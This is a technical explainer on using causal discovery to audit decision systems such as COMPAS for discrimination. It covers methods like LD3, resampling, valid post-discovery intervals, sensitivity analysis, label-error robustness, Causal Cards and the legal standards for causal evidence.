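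Splitting a block into its individual variables sometimes solves the problem, because the hidden cause may affect only some of them. It does not help if the hidden cause affects both race and the outcome directly. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) accepts the assumption throughout, while *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) relaxes it by allowing for hidden causes that link the attribute to the outcome, the mediators or the confounders.

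### Learning only the causes of the outcome

An auditor who wants to know only whether a decision responds directly to race does not need to know how all the other variables affect each other. Maasch and colleagues designed an algorithm for this question called LD3, short for "local discovery for direct discrimination". It looks only for the direct causes of the outcome:

1. Discard each variable that is unrelated to both race and the outcome.
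2. Discard each variable whose association with the outcome disappears after adjusting for race.
3. Set aside each variable that is unrelated to race in general but related to it among people with the same outcome. The outcome is a collider here, so these variables must be other causes of it.
4. Test each remaining variable, and then each one set aside, for an association with the outcome while holding race and the other candidates fixed. Keep those that are still associated, since they are the direct causes.
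5. Test race against the outcome while holding the direct causes from the main group fixed. If the two are still associated, draw an arrow from race to the outcome.

The number of tests LD3 runs grows in proportion to the number of variables, while in PC it can grow exponentially. LD3 also uses a single test to decide whether there is an arrow from race to the outcome, so the arrow does not have to pass the long series of tests that PC may run. A single test can still miss a weak effect, especially for a small group.

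The auditor then estimates a *controlled direct effect*, which compares the outcomes under two values of race while holding the mediators at a fixed value m:

CDE(m) = E(Y | do(X = x₁, W = m)) − E(Y | do(X = x₀, W = m))

LD3's version averages the controlled direct effect over the mediator values m in the population. The natural direct effect instead averages over the values that the mediators would take under x₀. The controlled effect needs fewer assumptions, but if race and the mediators interact, subtracting it from the total effect does not give the indirect effect.

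LD3 is guaranteed to find the outcome's direct causes, given enough data, if two main conditions hold. The outcome must not affect any other variable in the dataset, which is why Maasch and colleagues excluded later reoffending when they audited the COMPAS score. The data must also include every direct cause of the outcome, though other variables can be hidden. Like PC, LD3 assumes faithfulness and no cycles.

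The requirement to observe every direct cause is harder to meet. In a simulation with a true direct effect of 1.25, Maasch and colleagues hid one variable at a time. Hiding variables that did not directly affect the outcome left the estimate at 1.25. Hiding either of two confounders that did raised the estimate to about 1.7, an error of more than a third. Some violations mattered little; when they hid one mediator, LD3 used that mediator's cause instead and still estimated 1.25.

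Sample size matters too. On simulated data about Tuscan grape production, LD3 found 95% of the outcome's direct causes with 1,000 cases, compared with 65% for NOTEARS and 21% for PC. With 250 cases, LD3 found only 55%, while NOTEARS found 70%. LD3 made no false discoveries at any sample size, so its only errors were missed causes.

On COMPAS, LD3 found a direct arrow from race to the score at all three significance levels. Black defendants scored about 0.7 points higher on the ten-point scale than comparable white defendants. LD3 also found that juvenile offences affect the score, which the developer's documentation confirms. PC never found this effect. But the documentation mentions other factors that ProPublica's data may lack, and Maasch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out an explanation involving unobserved variables from those data alone.

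They also studied liver transplants, using records of 21,101 patients from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. LD3 found a direct effect of sex on the chance of receiving a liver in both periods. It also identified several factors that the allocation policy uses, including age, region and a score for the severity of liver disease. PC also found this effect of sex but usually missed some of the policy factors, and it took more than 2,000 times as long.

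LD3 cannot distinguish confounders from mediators, so it does not measure indirect effects. For reoffending, at the 0.5% level, it returned four direct causes (age, sex, prior offences and the charge) but not race. Plečko and Bareinboim, however, estimated an indirect effect of race of about 5 points. The auditor should therefore keep race in the diagram and state that the search did not cover indirect routes, so that readers do not conclude that race plays no part.

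### Protecting arrows from the sensitive attribute

An audit of particular causal paths needs a fuller graph, and the auditor can make that graph more reliable by restricting which arrows the algorithm may draw. The simplest restriction is that later variables cannot affect earlier ones. In the liver data, PC drew arrows from weight to sex and from blood type to age. The time-order rule would have prevented the first, and a ban on arrows into age would have prevented the second.

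For COMPAS, the order could be race, age and sex first, then juvenile offences, prior offences, the charge and finally the score. This order settles the direction of any arrow in 18 of the 21 pairs of variables. In the other three pairs, those among race, age and sex, the auditor can forbid ordinary arrows and allow double-headed ones.

Time order doesn't stop an algorithm from deleting true arrows. The graph that Rho and colleagues learned for the COMPAS score used background knowledge about direction and still had no path from race. An auditor can therefore start with arrows from race to every possible mediator and to the outcome, and remove one only for a stated reason. Three reasons are good enough:

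- The arrow contradicts the time order.
- The system's design rules it out, as when a score has no race input and the graph includes all its inputs.
- The estimated effect has an interval that lies entirely within a range that the auditor decided beforehand was too small to matter.

A non-significant test is not a good enough reason to delete a protected arrow. In the earlier example, a group makes up 5% of 1,000 people and faces a disadvantage of 0.3 standard deviations. GES would usually delete the arrow, and the audit would report an effect of zero. If the arrow were protected, the auditor would on average get an estimate of 0.3, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.58. That estimate is imprecise, but readers could see from it that the disadvantage could be large. The same rule would have required the language model in GoT-CD to justify deleting every arrow from sex in the Alzheimer's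 tests.

The estimated effect can still be close to zero when an arrow is protected, so protecting it does not build discrimination into the result. At the 1% and 5% levels, LD3 drew an arrow from race to reoffending, but the estimated effects were only 0.7 and 0.5 percentage points, and both intervals included zero.

Each protected arrow adds a quantity to estimate, and the intervals for small groups can be wide. A protected arrow that points the wrong way can make a confounder look like a mediator, so the auditor should not protect an arrow from race to age. Protected arrows need a distinct mark in the diagram because their presence is not evidence of an effect. For the same reason, an auditor cannot combine them with a rule that counts any direct arrow from race as discrimination.

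### Choosing a graph for the audit question

The table sets out what to keep for five common questions. "Unrelated variables" are those with no link to the attribute or the outcome.

| Audit question | What must stay | What can go | How to simplify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the total effect of race? | Confounders, or variables that block their routes | Mediators, variables that come after the outcome, unrelated variables | Latent projection |
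| Does the decision respond directly to race? | Every direct cause of the outcome | Variables that affect the outcome only through those causes | LD3, with race always shown |
| How much of the effect passes through all the mediators together? | Confounders, mediators, and common causes of mediators and outcome | Arrows within each block | Standard Fairness Model |
| How much passes through one mediator, such as prior offences? | Everything in the row above, plus the arrows between mediators | Unrelated variables | Time order and protected arrows |
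| What is the total effect of sex? | Confounders, and race if it is associated with sex in the data or if the effect may differ by race | Race in other cases, mediators, unrelated variables | Latent projection |

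## Estimating and reporting effects when the graph is uncertain

Even after an auditor has decided which variables and arrows must stay, the data may fit several graphs equally well. The remaining steps are to calculate the effect under each graph, check how much the answer depends on the sample and on unmeasured variables, and word the finding accurately.

### Calculate the effect under every graph that fits

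In the earlier example, race lowers education by 1 unit, each unit of education adds 2 points to a score, and race also lowers the score directly by 3 points. Each pair of variables is associated, and stays associated when the auditor holds the third fixed. Independence tests therefore can't determine the direction of any of the three edges. The equivalence class contains six graphs, one for each possible causal order of the variables.

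For each graph, the auditor estimates the total effect of race on the score by regressing the score on race and race's direct causes in that graph. If the score comes before race in the graph, the effect is zero.

| Causal order | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, education, score | −3 | −2 | −5 |
| Race, score, education | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Education, race, score | −3 | 0 | −3 |
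| Any of the three orders with the score before race | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without background knowledge, the total effect could be −5, −3 or 0. The auditor should list these values separately, because their average over the six graphs is −2.2, which isn't the effect under any of them. If the auditor knows that the score comes last, the total effect could be −5 or −3. If the auditor knows only that nothing in the graph causes race, the total effect is −5, but the direct effect could still be −3 or −5. The auditor needs both facts to determine both the total and direct effects.

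Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* that if nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute, then every other variable is either affected by the attribute in all graphs in the class or unaffected in all of them. A developer can then build a model from the unaffected variables alone, and its prediction for a person would be the same if that person's attribute were different.

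They tried this on the mathematics grades of 395 school students, with sex as the sensitive attribute and a graph learned by GES. In that graph, sex affected study time, going out, weekday drinking, and weekend drinking. A model that used every variable changed its predicted grade by 0.76 points on average when the researchers switched a student's sex. Leaving out sex alone reduced the change to 0.25, and leaving out the four affected variables as well reduced it to zero. The typical prediction error rose only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.51.

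But the zero depends on the graph, because variables that the graph shows as unaffected by sex cannot change when the calculation switches sex. If GES had left sex unconnected to the other variables, they would all have counted as unaffected, and a model that used them all would also have scored zero.

Later work uses interventional fairness, which lets the auditor name "admissible" variables through which an effect is acceptable, such as strength in hiring for a building firm. A model passes if its predictions have the same distribution whatever the value of the sensitive attribute, with the admissible variables held fixed. In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) show that a partly directed graph is enough to calculate these distributions, provided no undirected edge joins the attribute or an admissible variable to any of the remaining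 variables.

When the direction of some edges is unknown, one method averages the unfairness over the possible directions. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* groups variables into clusters and trains the model to reduce the worst unfairness across the possible adjustment sets. The worst case is the better guide for an audit, since an average can hide a plausible graph in which discrimination is severe. Both methods assume that no hidden variable confounds the measured ones.

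### Resample the data and relearn the graph

An equivalence class covers the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data. In a real sample, the algorithm may also have kept or deleted the wrong edges. To see how easily that could happen, the auditor can resample the rows with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, then learn the graph again.

Valério and colleagues built an audit around this idea:

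1. Draw many resamples and learn a partly directed graph from each, banning any arrows that background knowledge rules out.
2. List every graph in each equivalence class.
3. Fit equations to each graph, and use them to calculate what each person's other characteristics would have been with a different value of the sensitive attribute.
4. Feed the altered records into the model under audit and count how many predictions switch.

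They also measure how much the graphs disagree. An arrow that appears in a share p of the graphs has an entropy of −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Averaging this entropy over all arrows and dividing by ln 2 gives a number from 0, when the graphs agree on every arrow, to 1, when each arrow appears in half of them.

One analysis of COMPAS data used 100 resamples drawn from 4,920 Black and white defendants. It placed race, age and sex first in the causal order, with no arrows among the three, and produced 352 graphs. These were used to audit three models that predict reoffending without using race. For a gradient-boosted classifier, 28.8% of white defendants predicted not to reoffend would have been predicted to reoffend if they had been Black (95% interval 28.8% to 28.8%). For a logistic regression, the figure was 26.5% (24.5% to 29.1%).

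A result can still be wrong when its interval has zero width. The classifier and the 1,230 defendants in the test set stayed the same throughout, so the interval doesn't include the variation that would come from drawing a different test set. It also depends on the assumption that the banned arrows are absent from the true graph.

In their simulated data, banning one arrow greatly changed the estimate. When the only constraint on the algorithm was that the sensitive attribute came first, 59.5% of unfavourable predictions from a gradient-boosted classifier switched (interval 50.3% to 71.2%). When they instead banned the arrow from the attribute to one of the two other variables, 0.3% switched (interval 0 to 4.8%). Each interval excludes the other estimate, and at most one of the results can be right.

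Valério and colleagues suggest that the data don't support a restriction if it raises the entropy, but this rule risks rejecting sensible restrictions. When they sensibly required age, race, sex and native country to come before variables such as education and occupation in the Adult data, the entropy rose from 0.50 to 0.67. They point out that the algorithm had previously produced unrealistic arrows with low uncertainty. The restriction also changed the verdict from no discrimination, with high uncertainty, to discrimination against women, with low uncertainty. An auditor should therefore choose restrictions for reasons outside the data and report the verdict with and without any that are open to dispute.

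When counting graphs across resamples, it is better to give each resample equal weight, so that a resample doesn't count for more just because it left more arrows undirected. In the simulation without restrictions, 100 resamples gave 327 graphs. These totals imply that 91 resamples produced a class of three graphs and nine produced a class of six, so those nine supplied 54 of the 327 graphs, or 17%.

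For each route from race to the outcome, the auditor should report the share of resamples in which it appeared. In the earlier example, a group makes up 50 of 1,000 people and faces a disadvantage of 0.3 standard deviations. If the sample shows a gap of that size, GES leaves out the arrow from race, but it would draw the arrow in roughly 29% of resamples. A reader can tell from this that the arrow fell only a little short of the cut-off. A weaker complexity penalty would raise the share without any change in the data, so it isn't the probability that race has an effect.

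Resampling cannot reveal a variable that nobody recorded, since every resample has the same columns. In the earlier example with parental help left out, the resamples would give a direct effect of race close to −2.5 instead of −3, and with enough data the estimates would hardly vary.

### Why ordinary intervals are too narrow

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval assumes that the auditor chose the regression before seeing the data. *Confidence in Causal Discovery with Linear Causal Models* (Strieder, 2021) warns that learning a graph and then treating it as known gives intervals that are too optimistic. *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery* (Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues, 2022) calls this "double dipping". In a dataset with many unrelated variables, two will probably be correlated by chance. The discovery algorithm connects them because of that correlation, and the effect then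 looks real when it is estimated from the same data.

The problem can be large for the small group, where the true gap is 0.3 standard deviations and the estimate has a standard error of 0.145. GES keeps the arrow only if the estimated gap is at least 0.38, which happens in about 29% of samples. In those samples the estimates average 0.47, more than 50% above the true gap. In the other 71%, the audit reports zero. The audit therefore never reports an estimate close to the true gap, and it reports an interval that contains the true gap in only 26% of all samples.

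Sample splitting removes the exaggeration. The auditor learns the graph from half of the people and estimates the effects from the other half. Chance patterns in the first half that made the algorithm draw an arrow do not influence the data in the second half, so the ordinary confidence interval is valid again.

But splitting makes GES more likely to delete the arrow. Each half has only 25 members of the small group, so the probability that GES keeps the arrow falls from 29% to 15%, and the interval becomes about 40% wider. If the auditor prevents the algorithm from deleting the arrow from race before the search begins, the arrow's estimate no longer depends on whether the algorithm finds it. Splitting is then needed only for the parts of the graph that the algorithm still has to learn.

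Gradu and colleagues discuss two alternatives that use all the data for both steps. The simpler one, a Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of candidate graphs. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, so a 5% error rate becomes 0.2%. If the estimates are normally distributed, this makes the confidence interval 58% wider, and with ten variables it would be nearly five times its uncorrected width. Their own method adds random noise to the graph search, which limits how closely the graph can follow chance patterns in the data. In their experiments, it did better than splitting when there were many variables relative to the sample size. It works with score-based searches such as GES, while *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery* (2024) proposes a method for algorithms based on independence tests.

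Gradu and colleagues' intervals, like those from splitting, cover the effect as the learned graph defines it. Suppose the learned graph has no arrow from race to the score and implies an effect of −2.6. A valid interval around that value can be very narrow even though the true total effect is −5.

In *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, Zhao (2026) instead targets the true effect in linear models with normally distributed noise. The auditor computes an ordinary 95% interval under every candidate graph and reports all the intervals together. If the true graph is among the candidates, its interval is in the collection, so the collection contains the true effect at least 95% of the time. In the example with the score last, the auditor would report one interval around −5 and another around −3, leaving out the values between the two intervals.

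Picking one graph loses this guarantee. Zhao examines a case in which a variable could be either a confounder or a mediator. In the worst case, a nominal 95% interval contained the true effect at most 89% of the time when the analyst picked the graph that the data contradicted less, and at most 73% of the time when the analyst kept a default graph unless a test rejected it.

Zhao also shows that some weak arrows cause much bigger problems than others. If the link between the uncertain variable and the cause is weak, the two graphs give nearly the same effect, because little passes through that variable in either direction. The problem is greater when a different arrow is weak and that arrow is the only evidence for the direction of the link. The two graphs can then give very different effects even though the data barely distinguish between the graphs, and no single interval that covers both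 possibilities will shrink much as the sample grows. Time order can solve this problem, because an auditor who knows that race comes before prior offences doesn't need statistical evidence for the direction.

### How strong would a missing variable have to be?

None of these methods allows for a variable missing from every candidate graph. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a variable would have to be to overturn the finding. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett proposed a widely used version for linear regression in 2020. As *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains, it measures the strength of an omitted variable by the shares of variance the variable explains.

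Let a be the share of the variation in race that the missing variable explains, after the measured variables have explained what they can. Let b be the corresponding share for the outcome, after race and the measured variables. The bias can then be as large as

standard error × √df × √(a × b / (1 − a))

where df is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of cases minus the number of coefficients. The estimate itself is t standard errors from zero. The missing variable can therefore account for the entire estimate if the last factor is at least f = |t| / √df.

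The robustness value, RV, is the strength at which this happens when a and b are equal. Setting both to RV gives RV² / (1 − RV) = f², and solving for RV gives

RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Suppose the estimated effect of race has t = 4 with 996 degrees of freedom. Then f = 4 / √996 = 0.127 and RV = 0.119. A missing variable that explained 11.9% of the remaining variation in both race and the outcome could reduce the estimate to zero, but one that explained less of each could not. Explaining 6.2% of each would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant at the 5% level.

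The most likely alternative explanation for an apparent direct effect of race is an unmeasured mediator, such as neighbourhood. Race would then still lower the score, but indirectly.

Benchmarking helps an auditor judge whether 11.9% is a lot. The auditor picks an important measured variable, such as age, and calculates the same two shares for it. If age explains 4% of the remaining variation in race and 10% of the remaining variation in the score, a missing variable of the same strength gives √(0.04 × 0.10 / 0.96) = 0.065. This is about half of f, so such a variable could remove about half of the estimated effect.

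The comparison is useful only if the missing variable resembles the measured one. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) cautions that there is no inherent reason to expect the bias from measured variables to indicate the bias from unmeasured ones. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) adds that researchers can define the relative importance of measured and unmeasured variables in many ways, each leading to a different check. The auditor should choose the benchmark and the measure of relative importance in advance, and explain why no omitted variable is likely to be stronger than the benchmark.

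The robustness value (RV) also needs adapting for a finding of no effect, because RV is uninformatively zero whenever t is zero. A more useful measure is how strong a missing variable would have to be to hide an effect that matters. Suppose the estimated gap for the small group is zero. A disadvantage of 0.3 standard deviations is about two standard errors, so f = 0.066 and RV = 0.063. A missing variable that explained 6.3% of the remaining variation in both group membership and the outcome could therefore hide the whole disadvantage.

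### Errors in the labels and in who is included

The data can be faulty even when the graph is correct. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) studied three such faults in 14 standard fairness datasets. The recorded outcome may be a poor stand-in for the real one, as in the COMPAS data, which record new charges instead of new offences. The data may leave out part of the population, such as people to whom a bank refused loans. Or the organisation may influence the outcome through another policy, as a bank does when it sets interest rates that make repayment harder. Every dataset had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three.

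The researchers trained three kinds of model on each dataset to meet common statistical standards of fairness. They drew a causal graph of each fault, limited how large the fault could be, and used a program to find the most unfair result still compatible with the data. Demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions, was the most robust to these faults. Predictive parity was the least robust. It requires, for example, that the people a model flags as likely to reoffend go on to do so at the same rate in each group.

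Suppose a model flags 200 of a group's 1,000 defendants, and 120 of the 200 reoffend according to the records, a rate of 60%. If the records are wrong for 5% of the group, and all 50 errors concern flagged defendants, the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The share of defendants flagged is still 20%, because it doesn't depend on the reoffending records.

Combinations of faults had worse effects than single faults. On the Adult data, Fawkes and colleagues tested a model trained to have equal error rates for each group. With up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the data were compatible with the largest possible difference in error rates. These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall in the most damaging places, but an auditor has to give a reason for ruling out the worst case.

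Leaving an arrow out of the graph can make these ranges look reassuringly narrow. In a test on COMPAS, Fawkes and colleagues deleted the arrow from defendants' other characteristics to errors in the reoffending label. The ranges for two measures narrowed considerably, and the range for a third, the false negative rate, shrank to a single number. Deleting the arrow means assuming, for example, that among people of the same race who reoffend, the police are equally likely to catch those in heavily and lightly patrolled areas. Fawkes and colleagues recommend starting with few assumptions and adding them one at a time, so that readers can see which ones narrow the range.

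### Wording the finding

An audit can arrive at "no effect" in three ways that mean different things. The wording should tell the reader which one applies.

| What happened | Accurate wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is near zero | "The direct effect of race on reoffending is between −2.7 and +2.5 percentage points (95% interval)" | "Race has no direct effect" |
| The learned graph has no route | "GES drew no path from race to salary, so we did not estimate an effect along one" | "The effect of race on salary is zero" |
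| The route is unresolved | "The data do not settle whether education comes before race in the graph. The total effect is −5 if it does not and −3 if it does" | "We confirmed no effect of race" |

Whether an estimate near zero shows that the effect is small depends on the limit the auditor set beforehand. The interval in the first row is narrow enough to call the effect small if the limit is 3 points, but not if it is 2 points, in which case the audit should report the result as inconclusive.

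Zanna and colleagues would similarly accept a statement that "no race-related causal pathway was identified under this specification", but not a conclusion that race has no causal influence. Such qualifications tend to disappear between the analyst's report and a manager's summary. Their Causal Card is meant to prevent this by keeping the claim, its assumptions and the resulting decision on one form.

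The card has six fields. Here is one for the example of race, education and a score, where the auditor has compared a fuller graph with a sparse one that lacks the arrow from race to the score:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision context and fairness claim | An employer uses the score to choose whom to interview. Race means social position from birth. The claim is that race lowers the score directly, apart from its effect through education. |
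| Causal representation | The fuller graph has arrows from race to education, from race to the score and from education to the score. The sparse graph lacks the second of these. Both put race first and the score last. |
| Consequential assumptions and omissions | Nothing confounds race. The data lack age, which could make the direct effect look larger than it is, and parental help, which could make it look smaller. |
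| Stability and contestability | The direct effect is −3 in the fuller graph and 0 in the sparse one. The sparse graph leaves 2.4 points of the 5-point gap unexplained, so the data favour the fuller graph. |
| Epistemic status | Assumption-sensitive. The direct effect does not depend on the sparse graph, which the data contradict, but it does depend on the two missing variables. |
| Governance response | Do not certify the score as free of direct discrimination. Examine its inputs for proxies for race, and collect data on age and parental help. Do not expect equal education to close more than 2 points of the gap. |

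Zanna and colleagues offer three labels for the fifth field: stable, assumption-sensitive and unresolved. Each label applies to one claim, not to the whole graph. For example, the claim that race's total effect on the score is negative should have its own card, because both graphs support it, with effects of −5 and −2.6. The labels have no numerical thresholds, so two auditors could label the same result differently.

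Zanna and colleagues chose "assumption-sensitive / unresolved" for their own card on the Adult data because no fully directed path from a protected attribute to salary appeared in all three learned graphs. They have not tested whether auditors or managers understand the cards, or whether using them changes any decision. The third field also limits a card's usefulness, because an auditor who didn't think of parental help would leave it out of the card as well as the graph.

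### What courts and regulators ask of causal evidence

The but-for test makes discrimination law largely causal. Binkyte and colleagues write that courts want evidence that a judge or jury can follow without technical training, that independent experts can verify, and that meets admissibility rules such as the US *Daubert* standard. They expect some judges to prefer simpler statistical comparisons unless an expert can justify the causal model clearly.

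Simpler comparisons can be badly misleading. In Binkyte and colleagues' simulated hiring data, the employer hired 28.9% of liberals and 37.3% of conservatives. Most of that gap came from socioeconomic status. The total effect of being liberal was positive, at 2.7 percentage points, because liberals did more community service, which the employer valued, but the direct effect was 11.7 points against liberals. A lawyer could use the same data to argue for or against discrimination, so the expert has to establish which effect the legal claim concerns.

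People who challenge an algorithm often can't get evidence about their own case. In *Pickett*, which concerned software for matching DNA samples, experts testified that reverse-engineering the program could take eight and a half years. In that case and in *Loomis*, which concerned COMPAS, the courts instead relied on experts' general evaluations of the systems. But evidence that COMPAS predicts well in general doesn't show whether race changed a particular defendant's score.

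Binkyte and colleagues compare total effects, which can be done without looking inside the program. In their simulation, being liberal raised the chance of being hired by 2.7 points under human decisions but lowered it by 8.4 points under an algorithm that relied mainly on where applicants lived. This suggests that the algorithm is the source of the harm. The comparison still requires the applicants' data and a graph that identifies the confounders.

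European law gives claimants limited help in obtaining such data. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision. Binkyte and colleagues read it as covering the reasons for the decision but not the system's inner workings. They also point out that claimants must first show that the decision significantly affected them. A proposed directive on AI liability would have let victims request further evidence, but the EU withdrew it, and the revised Product Liability Directive doesn't cover discrimination.

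A finding from a learned graph has several weaknesses as evidence. An opposing expert can present another graph from the same equivalence class, which fits the data equally well and may give a different effect. If the finding is a zero effect inferred from a missing arrow, the expert can also point out that nobody estimated it. Judges who apply *Daubert* may consider a method's known error rate, and error rates have been high in some published tests. In the Alzheimer's study, 12 of 15 graphs from a language model led to the wrong verdict about sex. An auditor can answer some of these objections by justifying each arrow from outside knowledge and giving the other side the data, the code and the results for the rejected graphs.

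Even a correct graph usually gives an average effect for a group, while a but-for claim is often about one person. Suppose race lowers everyone's score by exactly 5 points and the employer interviews applicants who score at least 60. An applicant with 57 points would have had an interview but for race, while one with 40 points would still have been rejected. If the 5 points are only an average, the effect on the first applicant could be smaller than the 3 points they needed, and the audit alone can't settle their claim.
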